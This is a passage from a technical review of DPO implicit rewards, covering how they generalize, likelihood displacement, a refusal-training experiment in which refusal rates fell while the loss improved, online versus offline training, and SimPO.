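The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Both kinds ranked more than 99 percent of the training pairs correctly.

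For the UltraFeedback models, GPT-4.1 reworded the test responses with as little word overlap as possible, or translated them into French or Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. They used maths and code to test the change of domain. For the RewardMATH models, they used the maths problems in RewardBench to test the change of wording, and chat and code to test the change of domain. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

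| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other maths problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5 | 51.7 |

On chat data, the explicit model was already 10.6 points more accurate than the implicit reward on the original wording, and rewording the responses didn't noticeably widen that gap. Paraphrasing reduced the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, and the explicit model was still more accurate on the paraphrased responses in all 18 comparisons (six models, three runs each). Translation into French reduced the explicit model's accuracy more, by 10.7 points against 3.0 for the implicit reward.

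Razin and colleagues attribute the existing gap to a mild change in wording, since responses in the ordinary test set resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens. This explanation is plausible, but anything else that weakened the implicit reward on new chat data would produce the same numbers.

The maths results are harder to explain in another way. The implicit and explicit rewards were both about 97 percent accurate on new pairs from RewardMATH. On RewardBench's maths problems, the implicit reward fell to chance while the explicit model remained almost perfect. However, the RewardBench result comes from one test set of 200 pairs, which differs from RewardMATH in its problems as well as its wording.

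The implicit reward often did better than the explicit model when the domain changed. After training on chat, it ranked 73.7 percent of RewardBench's maths pairs correctly, compared with 51.3 percent for the explicit model, though the two were level on RewardMATH. On code it was ahead after either kind of training, by 7.6 and 13.6 points. Razin and colleagues do not establish the cause, but sensitivity to exact tokens may help on code, since many of the paired programs are nearly identical.

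Implicit rewards may not have a dependable advantage in new domains. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7 percent on RewardBench's Reasoning section, and an explicit reward model scored 83.0 percent. When they trained on Chatbot Arena instead, the implicit reward scored higher, 73.6 percent to 62.0. Their UltraFeedback training set had about 100,000 examples, compared with Razin and colleagues' 2,000, which may be one reason the two studies' results conflict.

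Additional tests support the token-based explanation. The implicit reward also differs from the explicit one in that it uses the representations at every position, not only the last, and subtracts a reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues built an explicit model that averages the representations over all positions, and an implicit reward without a reference model. Each behaved much like the standard version of its type, but they tested this on only one language model.

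They also tested a reward computed by asking the language model whether a response is correct and taking its probability of answering "Yes". This reward also uses token probabilities, but always for the same token, however the response is worded. It was 66.6 percent accurate on the reworded and translated chat responses and 91.8 percent accurate on the RewardBench maths problems, far closer to the explicit model than to the implicit reward. Token probabilities can therefore provide a robust reward. The weakness seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, although the "Yes" reward was also trained with a different loss.

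### Too little data or limited capacity

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, attribute the gap to the difficulty of what DPO has to learn. An explicit model needs to learn only the reward of a finished response. A policy has to choose each token according to how promising the possible continuations are. At the optimum, its probability for the next token $y_t$ is

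$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;e^{\,q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\beta}$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For earlier tokens, it is a kind of average reward over all the ways the reference model might continue the response, weighted towards high rewards. Even if the reward is simple, $q^*$ may be complicated, because it also depends on which continuations the reference model is likely to write.

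Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, an explicit model trained to favour few features has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least on the order of $d/n$. The first bound shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows, so the proof establishes an advantage for the explicit model only when $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, that is about 14,500 pairs, ignoring constants. The theorem also bounds the error only on pairs in the dataset, not on unfamiliar ones.

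If scarce data caused the gap, more data should close it, and on familiar responses it may do so. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 Large, the explicit model's advantage appeared as they reduced the training set from 9,000 pairs towards 1,000. On UltraFeedback's own test data, the gap was 10.6 points in Razin and colleagues' experiments but between −0.1 and 2.7 points across three models in Lin and colleagues' experiments, which used far more data. The models and settings differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. On unfamiliar data, Lin and colleagues' three models still had gaps of 1.3 to 3.6 points.

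Shi and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' averages as evidence that DPO learns rewards less efficiently. The averages support this for chat data but not for maths, where 1,000 pairs were enough for both rewards to reach 97 percent. The two rewards then diverged on problems from another source.

Limited capacity is a separate explanation that would apply even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues prove that if the explicit model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the explicit model is too limited, the result reverses. They argue that when the two models are the same size, the policy is more likely to be too limited, because $q^*$ is the more complex target.

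According to Gopalan and colleagues, DPO in that situation selects the reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the raters', among those the policy's parameters can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares it. Their theory predicts that changing the mix of comparisons can change the ranking, even with the same raters and no labelling errors. Their detailed analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate for large $\beta$, whereas Lin and colleagues used 0.03 and Razin and colleagues used 0.01.

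A capacity limit should matter less in larger networks. In Lin and colleagues' table, the average gap on unfamiliar data falls from 3.7 points for Gemma 2B to 1.4 for Gemma 7B, but it is 3.2 for Mistral 7B, so the evidence is mixed. The limit would have to affect how the reward generalizes to other responses, because Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards ranked the training pairs almost perfectly.

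### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

A DPO policy both scores responses and writes them, while an explicit reward model only scores them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this is why training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning works better than DPO. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one, so preference data may be enough to learn a good reward model but not to learn a good policy directly. With reinforcement learning, the search for a policy can then be limited to those that are optimal for some simple reward model.

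The supporting experiment keeps the loss, the human data and the number of training steps the same. On a summarization task, DPO on the original pairs gave Pythia 1.4B a win rate of 49.7 percent against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO, guided by an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs, gave 56.1 percent. Doubling ordinary DPO training gave only 52.2 percent.

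These are results about policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may contribute to them. They reject it as an explanation for inaccurate rewards. Let $C$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt. Their Theorem 1 states that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ even if

$$\pi(C\mid x)\;\le\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(C\mid x)\;e^{\,\delta/\beta}$$

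If the reference model almost never answers correctly, the policy may almost never do so either, even when its implicit reward ranks the responses perfectly. Any positive margin $\delta$ counts as a correct ranking, so the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ by which the policy raises the reference model's odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one can be arbitrarily close to 1.

The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it or how much data that would take. In the experiment with tours through a graph, training produced an implicit reward that recognized valid tours slightly better than an explicit model did, even though the policy didn't learn to write any. If the difficulty of generating made implicit rewards inaccurate, the explicit model should have done much better on this task.

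### Changing what the log-ratio learns

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a more recent approach, which keeps the log-ratio but changes the training target. It studies implicit rewards that grade the individual steps of a maths solution. Such a reward is usually trained only on whether the final answer was right, so training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over the whole solution. Many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit equally well, and some credit formatting instead of correct reasoning.

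Their method trains the score of every partial solution. After $t$ tokens, the score is the average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Training pushes this score above a fixed positive threshold at every position of a solution that ends correctly, and below the corresponding negative threshold if it ends wrongly. The label records whether this particular continuation succeeded, not whether each step is right. Over many solutions, the score comes to reflect how promising a partial solution is.

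Gao and colleagues tested the method on ProcessBench, which measures how well a reward locates errors in step-by-step solutions. Its solutions are formatted differently from those used in training. With Qwen3-0.6B, the method's average F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 39.1, compared with 27.8 for a DPO reward and 25.4 for an earlier implicit reward trained on final outcomes. The improvement was smaller for choosing the best of several complete solutions, where the method's accuracy was 28.1 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for the DPO reward and 26.3 percent for the earlier implicit reward.

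This is good evidence that the training target accounts for some of the weakness of implicit rewards. The implications for paraphrases are less clear. If the target is the main problem, training on partial responses should also make the reward more robust to rewording. But Razin and colleagues' formula suggests that much of the problem would remain, because the new loss still works by changing the probabilities of particular tokens. The ProcessBench comparison can't settle this because it changes the solutions' format without isolating their wording, and all three rewards are implicit.

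## What the policy writes when it is sampled

Nearly every test so far has scored existing responses, but users receive new ones, which the policy samples one token at a time. Training on a fixed set of pairs can change those samples in ways that neither the reward margin nor the likelihood margin reflects.

### When both responses become less likely

In the original rice example, training made answer A more likely and answer B less likely. The table compares that outcome with one in which both answers become less likely.

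| | A rises, B falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of A (preferred) | −60 to −56 | −60 to −62 |
| Log-probability of B | −50 to −52 | −50 to −58 |
| Reward margin at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| DPO loss | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Likelihood margin | −4 | −4 |

Both margins and the loss are identical, but in the right-hand column the policy has become less likely to write the preferred answer.

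In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training reduces the loss but also reduces the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

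The two rice answers lose too little probability for the loss itself to matter. But an update that makes one string less likely also affects many similar strings, which together can make up much of what the policy writes. We can't tell from the pair alone which responses gain probability.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is unavoidable. They average the implicit reward over responses sampled from the reference model:

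$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over answers sampled from the reference model, is the negative of a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero at the start of training and below zero whenever the policy differs from the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50 percent and training changes these to 80 and 20 percent, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22.

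The preferred answer still gained probability in that example. The argument applies to chosen responses as a group only if they resemble samples from the reference model. Developers often ensure this by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, and the average implicit reward of those responses should then fall. Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries fit this prediction. With this fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell during DPO while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

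Chosen responses match reference samples only approximately, because fine-tuning on one response per prompt doesn't reproduce the distribution the responses came from. The equation also doesn't determine which responses gain probability, so it can't distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement.

The average implicit reward over the policy's own samples is the KL penalty from the RLHF objective, so it can't be negative, however good or bad the samples are. If a policy had learned to write nonsense, that nonsense would still have a positive implicit reward on average.

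### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues used single-token answers to see where the lost probability ends up. They asked three models whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

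| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

When the two training answers had opposite meanings, the tokens that became more likely were other spellings of the preferred answer. When the two answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also became more likely. A model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" could therefore become more likely to answer "Yes", even as its reward margin improved.

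The more detailed results show that the swing to the opposite answer was often temporary. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average in OLMo-1B. By step 25, a lowercase "no" after a space had gained 0.90, and "Yes" was no longer among the three biggest gainers. In Gemma-2B, "No" itself had gained 0.84 by step 100. The experiment shows that this swing can happen while the margin grows, but not that it usually lasts until the end of training.

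This happens because of how a model computes its probabilities. A token's logit, its score before normalization, is the inner product of the hidden representation $h$ and that token's row $W_z$ in the unembedding matrix. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{chosen}}-W_{\text{rejected}}$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two rows have in common, and the logit rises for every token whose row has a positive inner product with the difference.

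For example, give each token two invented coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), because their disagreement coordinates cancel. A step equal to this difference leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

| Token | Before | After | Implicit reward at $\beta=0.1$ |
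|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.59 | +0.07 |

The reward margin has risen to 0.1 in the intended direction, and "Yes" is now the most likely answer. The implicit reward reflects this change, since "Yes" has the highest reward of the three answers, but the change isn't visible from the training pair alone. The earlier one-word version of the rice question couldn't show this effect because it held the representations fixed.

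For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes. The score partly reflects length. Almost all the representations have positive inner products with one another, so pairs with a longer rejected response tend to score higher.

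### Training a model to refuse

The same study contains the clearest case of reward improving while behaviour worsened. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had each model write two responses to each. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a separate reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass over the data.

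| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the held-out prompts showed similar drops. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so the researchers weren't balancing safety against helpfulness.

The training loss fell below its starting value of $\log 2$ in these runs. The loss is a convex function of the reward margin, so an average loss below $\log 2$ guarantees a positive average margin. A developer watching the usual training statistics would have seen DPO appear to work as intended while the model became less safe.

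Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. On those pairs, the reward margin measured which wording of a refusal the model had learned to favour, not whether it favoured refusing over complying. As with "No" and "Never", what the two responses had in common largely cancelled out, and the log-probability of the preferred refusals fell.

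Other experiments support this explanation. After adjustment for length, similarity scores tended to be highest for pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. Training only on the refusal pairs reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on the non-refusal pairs. When the training data instead consisted of human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal from a range of models, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop.

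The size of the drop may depend on the learning rate. For each dataset, the researchers chose the largest rate that still left the loss below its starting value. That rate was five times higher for the models' own responses than for the human-labelled pairs, so the comparison between those two datasets isn't exact. But the learning rate can't fully explain the drop, because training at the same high rate on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores avoided it.

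Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Harmful displacement is unusually easy to detect in a refusal experiment because a judge can sort almost every response into one of two categories. In ordinary chat, it is much harder to tell whether the responses that gained probability are better or worse.

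### Better classifiers, worse writers

The refusal experiment shows one way a policy's rankings can differ from its behaviour. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general relationship between the two across many training runs. They compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, with online training, which uses the current policy's own responses.

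Their setup removes many of the usual differences between online and offline methods. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement and relabelled four datasets covering Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Offline policies with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, the researchers trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same pairs and used it to judge the policies' samples. Both kinds of policy used the same loss, identity preference optimization (IPO). Finally, the 11-billion-parameter model judged each policy's responses against those of a strong baseline on 2,048 prompts.

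At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The differences were larger on the summarization and helpfulness datasets than on the other two.

But the offline policies were better classifiers. When Tang and colleagues used the sign of the reward margin to pick the better response in each dataset pair, the offline policies were right about 60 to 70 percent of the time, and the online policies around 50 percent or slightly less. These estimates come from 256 pairs, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, and the online policies' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. The gap between the two kinds of policy is too large to be explained by sampling error.

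The implicit reward's accuracy had little correlation with win rate even among the offline policies. Looking at these policies separately avoids the contrast between online and offline training, which could have made accuracy and win rate appear to trade off. At least in these experiments, accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between checkpoints.

Tang and colleagues attribute the online policies' weak classification to their changing training data. Once an online policy learns to favour one of its current responses, it starts to write different ones, and the next update uses those. Training therefore does little to make it accurate on an old dataset whose responses it no longer writes. An offline policy trains on the same responses throughout, so it can reduce its loss by separating them more sharply without writing anything better.

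The log-probabilities fit this account. The winning responses became less likely in every experiment, and the fall was steepest in the offline runs. The reference model had learned from both the winning and the losing responses, so the equation in *From r to Q* requires only that their implicit rewards fall on average. The winning responses could therefore have become more likely while the losing ones fell further.

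Better training responses didn't solve the problem. Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the samples of a finished online policy, which had a high win rate. The policy trained on this dataset still had a low win rate, although in theory it should have outperformed the policy that generated the data. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting model worked better, apparently because they were close to what the policy was already generating. Training an offline policy on all the responses from an online run, in shuffled order, also brought little improvement, except on the Chatbot Arena data.

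Two later analyses also emphasize which responses the pairs contain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if the data include no excellent responses, the DPO loss contains no explicit signal to make such responses more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient and speed up learning. But Tang and colleagues found that good responses helped little when they were too far from what the policy would write.

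The experiments used T5 models, which were already behind the state of the art in 2024. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The researchers didn't run these experiments with DPO, but they expect similar results because earlier comparisons found that DPO and the loss they used behave alike.

### Can a policy rank its own samples?

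Tang and colleagues found that none of their policies, online or offline, had an implicit reward that ranked pairs of the policy's own samples significantly better than guessing. At the theoretical optimum, the implicit reward would rank these pairs perfectly, as long as the judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If it ranked them correctly in practice, a mismatch on old dataset responses might not matter.

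This is the most direct test of whether an implicit reward describes the quality of what the policy writes, and the reward failed it. It failed partly because two samples from one policy are often similar in quality and therefore hard to rank. The test could also have missed a small ability to rank them, since with 256 pairs a true accuracy of 55 percent would often be statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent. When Lin and colleagues used an implicit reward to select among Gemma 2B's own responses, two rounds of training raised the win rate by only one point, which is consistent with a weak signal.

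The likelihood a policy assigns to its outputs is also an unreliable guide to their quality. Rafailov and colleagues generated summaries with beam search, which favours likely responses. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent, as judged by GPT-4. Beyond five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. A wider search should have kept helping if more likely summaries were always better.

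### Recognizing a tour without writing one

In the graph experiment described earlier, the implicit reward recognized valid tours with 99.3 percent accuracy, but the policy never wrote one. A program can check whether a tour is valid, so this result doesn't depend on a fallible judge. Razin and colleagues, in their 2025 study of implicit rewards, trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs of ten points each and tested it on 200 more. They sampled one tour per graph from the policy in each of three training runs.

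That makes 3,600 failed attempts, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 1,200. Since ten points have 181,440 possible round trips and only a tiny fraction are valid in a given graph, training could have improved the policy somewhat without producing any valid tours. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ also gave accurate rankings but no valid tours.

Their Theorem 1, stated earlier, allows for this, and its proof constructs such a policy. Start with the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone and rescale so that the total is one. The implicit reward of every correct response is now exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, the new policy does so with probability

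$$\frac{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1+p\,(e^{\delta/\beta}-1)}$$

The table shows the result for $\delta=0.02$ and $\beta=0.01$, which multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4.

| Reference model's success rate | Policy's success rate | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 100% |

The implicit reward has the same accuracy and margin in every row, but the rows differ in how often the reference model was already right. A perfect implicit reward can therefore accompany a large improvement in behaviour or one too small to notice.

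The theorem also covers cases where the reference model's chance of success shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the problems grow. A policy with a fixed margin can then rank every answer correctly while the number of samples it needs to produce a correct one grows faster than any polynomial.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues asked whether the other ranking, by the policy's own likelihoods, predicts the win rate. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one pass over Anthropic's data. At a series of checkpoints, they measured ranking accuracy and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses to 500 training prompts with the reference model's.

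Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The training and test losses were both still falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting, and someone relying on either loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

A further experiment changed the influence of the reference model directly. Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference margin in the DPO loss by a constant $\gamma$:

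$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\pi-\gamma\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0$, the loss does not depend on the reference model, and a loss below $\log 2$ means the policy ranks the pair correctly by likelihood. The higher $\gamma$ is, the lower the loss must be before the policy correctly ranks a pair that the reference model misranks. The researchers trained nine models with $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, which gives the reference model more influence than in ordinary DPO.

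Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. They suggest that a policy still close to the reference model keeps that ability, and that changes in its rankings can then lead to better text. The experiment doesn't test this explanation separately.

The early correlation is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two quantities that improve with training will rise together over the checkpoints of a single run. It doesn't show that a model with higher ranking accuracy will write better than a separately trained model with lower accuracy. Tang and colleagues compared policies trained with different methods and found little correlation, although they measured accuracy by implicit reward. Chen and colleagues tested only one model family on one dataset, so the distance at which the two measures diverge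 could be quite different for other models and datasets.

### When scores on existing responses predict new ones

Developers still use rankings of existing responses to judge DPO training. *AgenticGen* (2026) describes a system that generates video advertisements and uses DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had performed better commercially. Average preference accuracy was 50.2 percent before DPO and 57.4 percent after it, but the first figure comes from ranking responses by likelihood and the second from ranking them by implicit reward. The baseline may have needed a different score because every implicit reward is zero before training.

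Changing the score alone can produce a larger difference than this, as it did for the Qwen3-4B checkpoint described earlier. The rise in *AgenticGen* is evidence that training moved probability towards the better-performing response in each pair, but it doesn't establish that the policy writes better advertisements.

The definition of the implicit reward does give an exact link to behaviour, but it requires the right responses. Let $C$ be any category of response, such as refusals. The policy's probability of writing something in $C$ is the sum over its members of the reference probability times $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this ratio equals $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Dividing by the reference model's probability of $C$ gives

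$$\frac{\pi(C\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(C\mid x)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\;y\in C)}\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

We can estimate how much more often the policy writes a given kind of response than the reference model does by sampling responses of that kind from the reference model and averaging $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over them. This estimate accounts for all the ways of wording an answer, unlike a ranking of individual strings.

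In the refusal experiment, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, a factor of 0.45, while its rate of other responses rose by a factor of 2.6. If these rates came from a single prompt and from unmodified sampling, 0.45 and 2.6 would be the averages of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the original model's refusals and non-refusals, and the problem would have been visible in the implicit reward. The training responses were themselves sampled from the original model, but the reward margin compares only the two responses in a pair, and in most pairs both were refusals.

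The estimate works best when the policy is close to the reference model. As the policy moves away, rare responses with very large ratios increasingly dominate the average, and an ordinary sample will probably miss them. The number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, from on the order of 22,000 at 10 nats to hundreds of millions at 20 nats. This may partly explain why scores on existing responses lose their predictive value as training proceeds, although Chen and colleagues measured distance between weights, not KL divergence.

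Sampling from the policy works at any distance from the reference model and doesn't require calculating a reward. A few hundred responses from the trained Llama model were enough to show that it had stopped refusing most of the requests.

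## Training objectives that make reward and likelihood agree

If the mismatch between reward and likelihood harms DPO models, removing it should produce better text and a reward that describes the policy more accurately. Several variants of DPO provide evidence on this, but most also change how training handles length or how far it separates the preferred and rejected responses, so their gains are hard to attribute to closer agreement between reward and likelihood.

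### SimPO

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO so that the reward and the length-normalized likelihood agree by definition. The reward is $\beta$ times the policy's average log-probability per token, and the loss has no reference model:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\mu\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\mu$ is a target margin. A pair keeps at least half of its maximum training weight until the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by $\mu$. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and a $\mu$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

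On the rice question, the average log-probability per token before training is −1.5 for the warning (answer A) and −1.92 for answer B. With $\beta=2$, SimPO's reward is already 0.85 higher for the warning, whereas every DPO reward starts at zero. After the training in the original example, the margin would be 1.2. The policy would still be about 55 times as likely to write answer B word for word as the warning, because SimPO's reward uses the average log-probability per token, while the odds of sampling an answer depend on the total.

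Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO in four settings. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs. In the "Instruct" settings, they started from a released chat model and used it to generate the responses in the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent.

| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
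|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

In its original evaluation, SimPO beat DPO in every setting, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Later comparisons only partly agree. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused the preference data and followed the published settings. SimPO again won on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Base, where it had originally led by 7.5 points, it scored 13.5 percent to DPO's 18.6. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found SimPO ahead on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.7 points for a Mistral model and 5.0 for a Llama model, but 3.8 points behind for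 OLMo-7B.

The evidence on reward accuracy is also mixed. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's reward ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs more accurately than DPO's. In Im and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, SimPO's reward was more accurate for two of three models, by about 1.5 points, but 10.9 points less accurate for the third, OLMo. SimPO was ahead in four of their nine comparisons across three models and three test datasets. However, they divided every reward by length, so the DPO reward they tested differs from the one DPO normally trains.

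Deng and colleagues report a larger accuracy gap with Llama-3-Base, 64.7 percent for DPO and 78.1 percent for SimPO. Their definition of accuracy omits the reference model from DPO's score. If their experiments used this definition, they compared SimPO's reward with DPO's likelihood, and the gap is little evidence of which reward is better.

Raising SimPO's reward accuracy doesn't reliably improve the policy. When Meng and colleagues increased the target margin, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. A mismatch between the reward and the per-token likelihood can't explain the decline, because the two were identical up to a constant throughout. These accuracies were also measured on existing responses, so they don't show whether the reward can rank the policy's own samples. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies did no better than guessing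 at that task.

### Separating agreement from length control

Meng and colleagues also removed SimPO's two main components one at a time. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without a target margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9 | 19.1 |

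Without length normalization, the reward is proportional to a response's total log-probability, so it ranks any two responses by how likely the policy is to generate them. This is the strictest form of agreement between reward and likelihood, yet the policy did worse than DPO in both settings. It wrote long, repetitive text, and the rank correlation between response length and log-probability per token rose to 0.82. Some of the drop in performance may be due to an unsuitable $\beta$, since total log-probabilities differ between responses by much more than per-token averages do.

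Another method in the same study, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), also uses the total log-probability as its reward and adds a term that makes the chosen response more likely. It scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. It sometimes beat DPO on Arena-Hard, but its responses were about 50 percent longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard doesn't penalize length.

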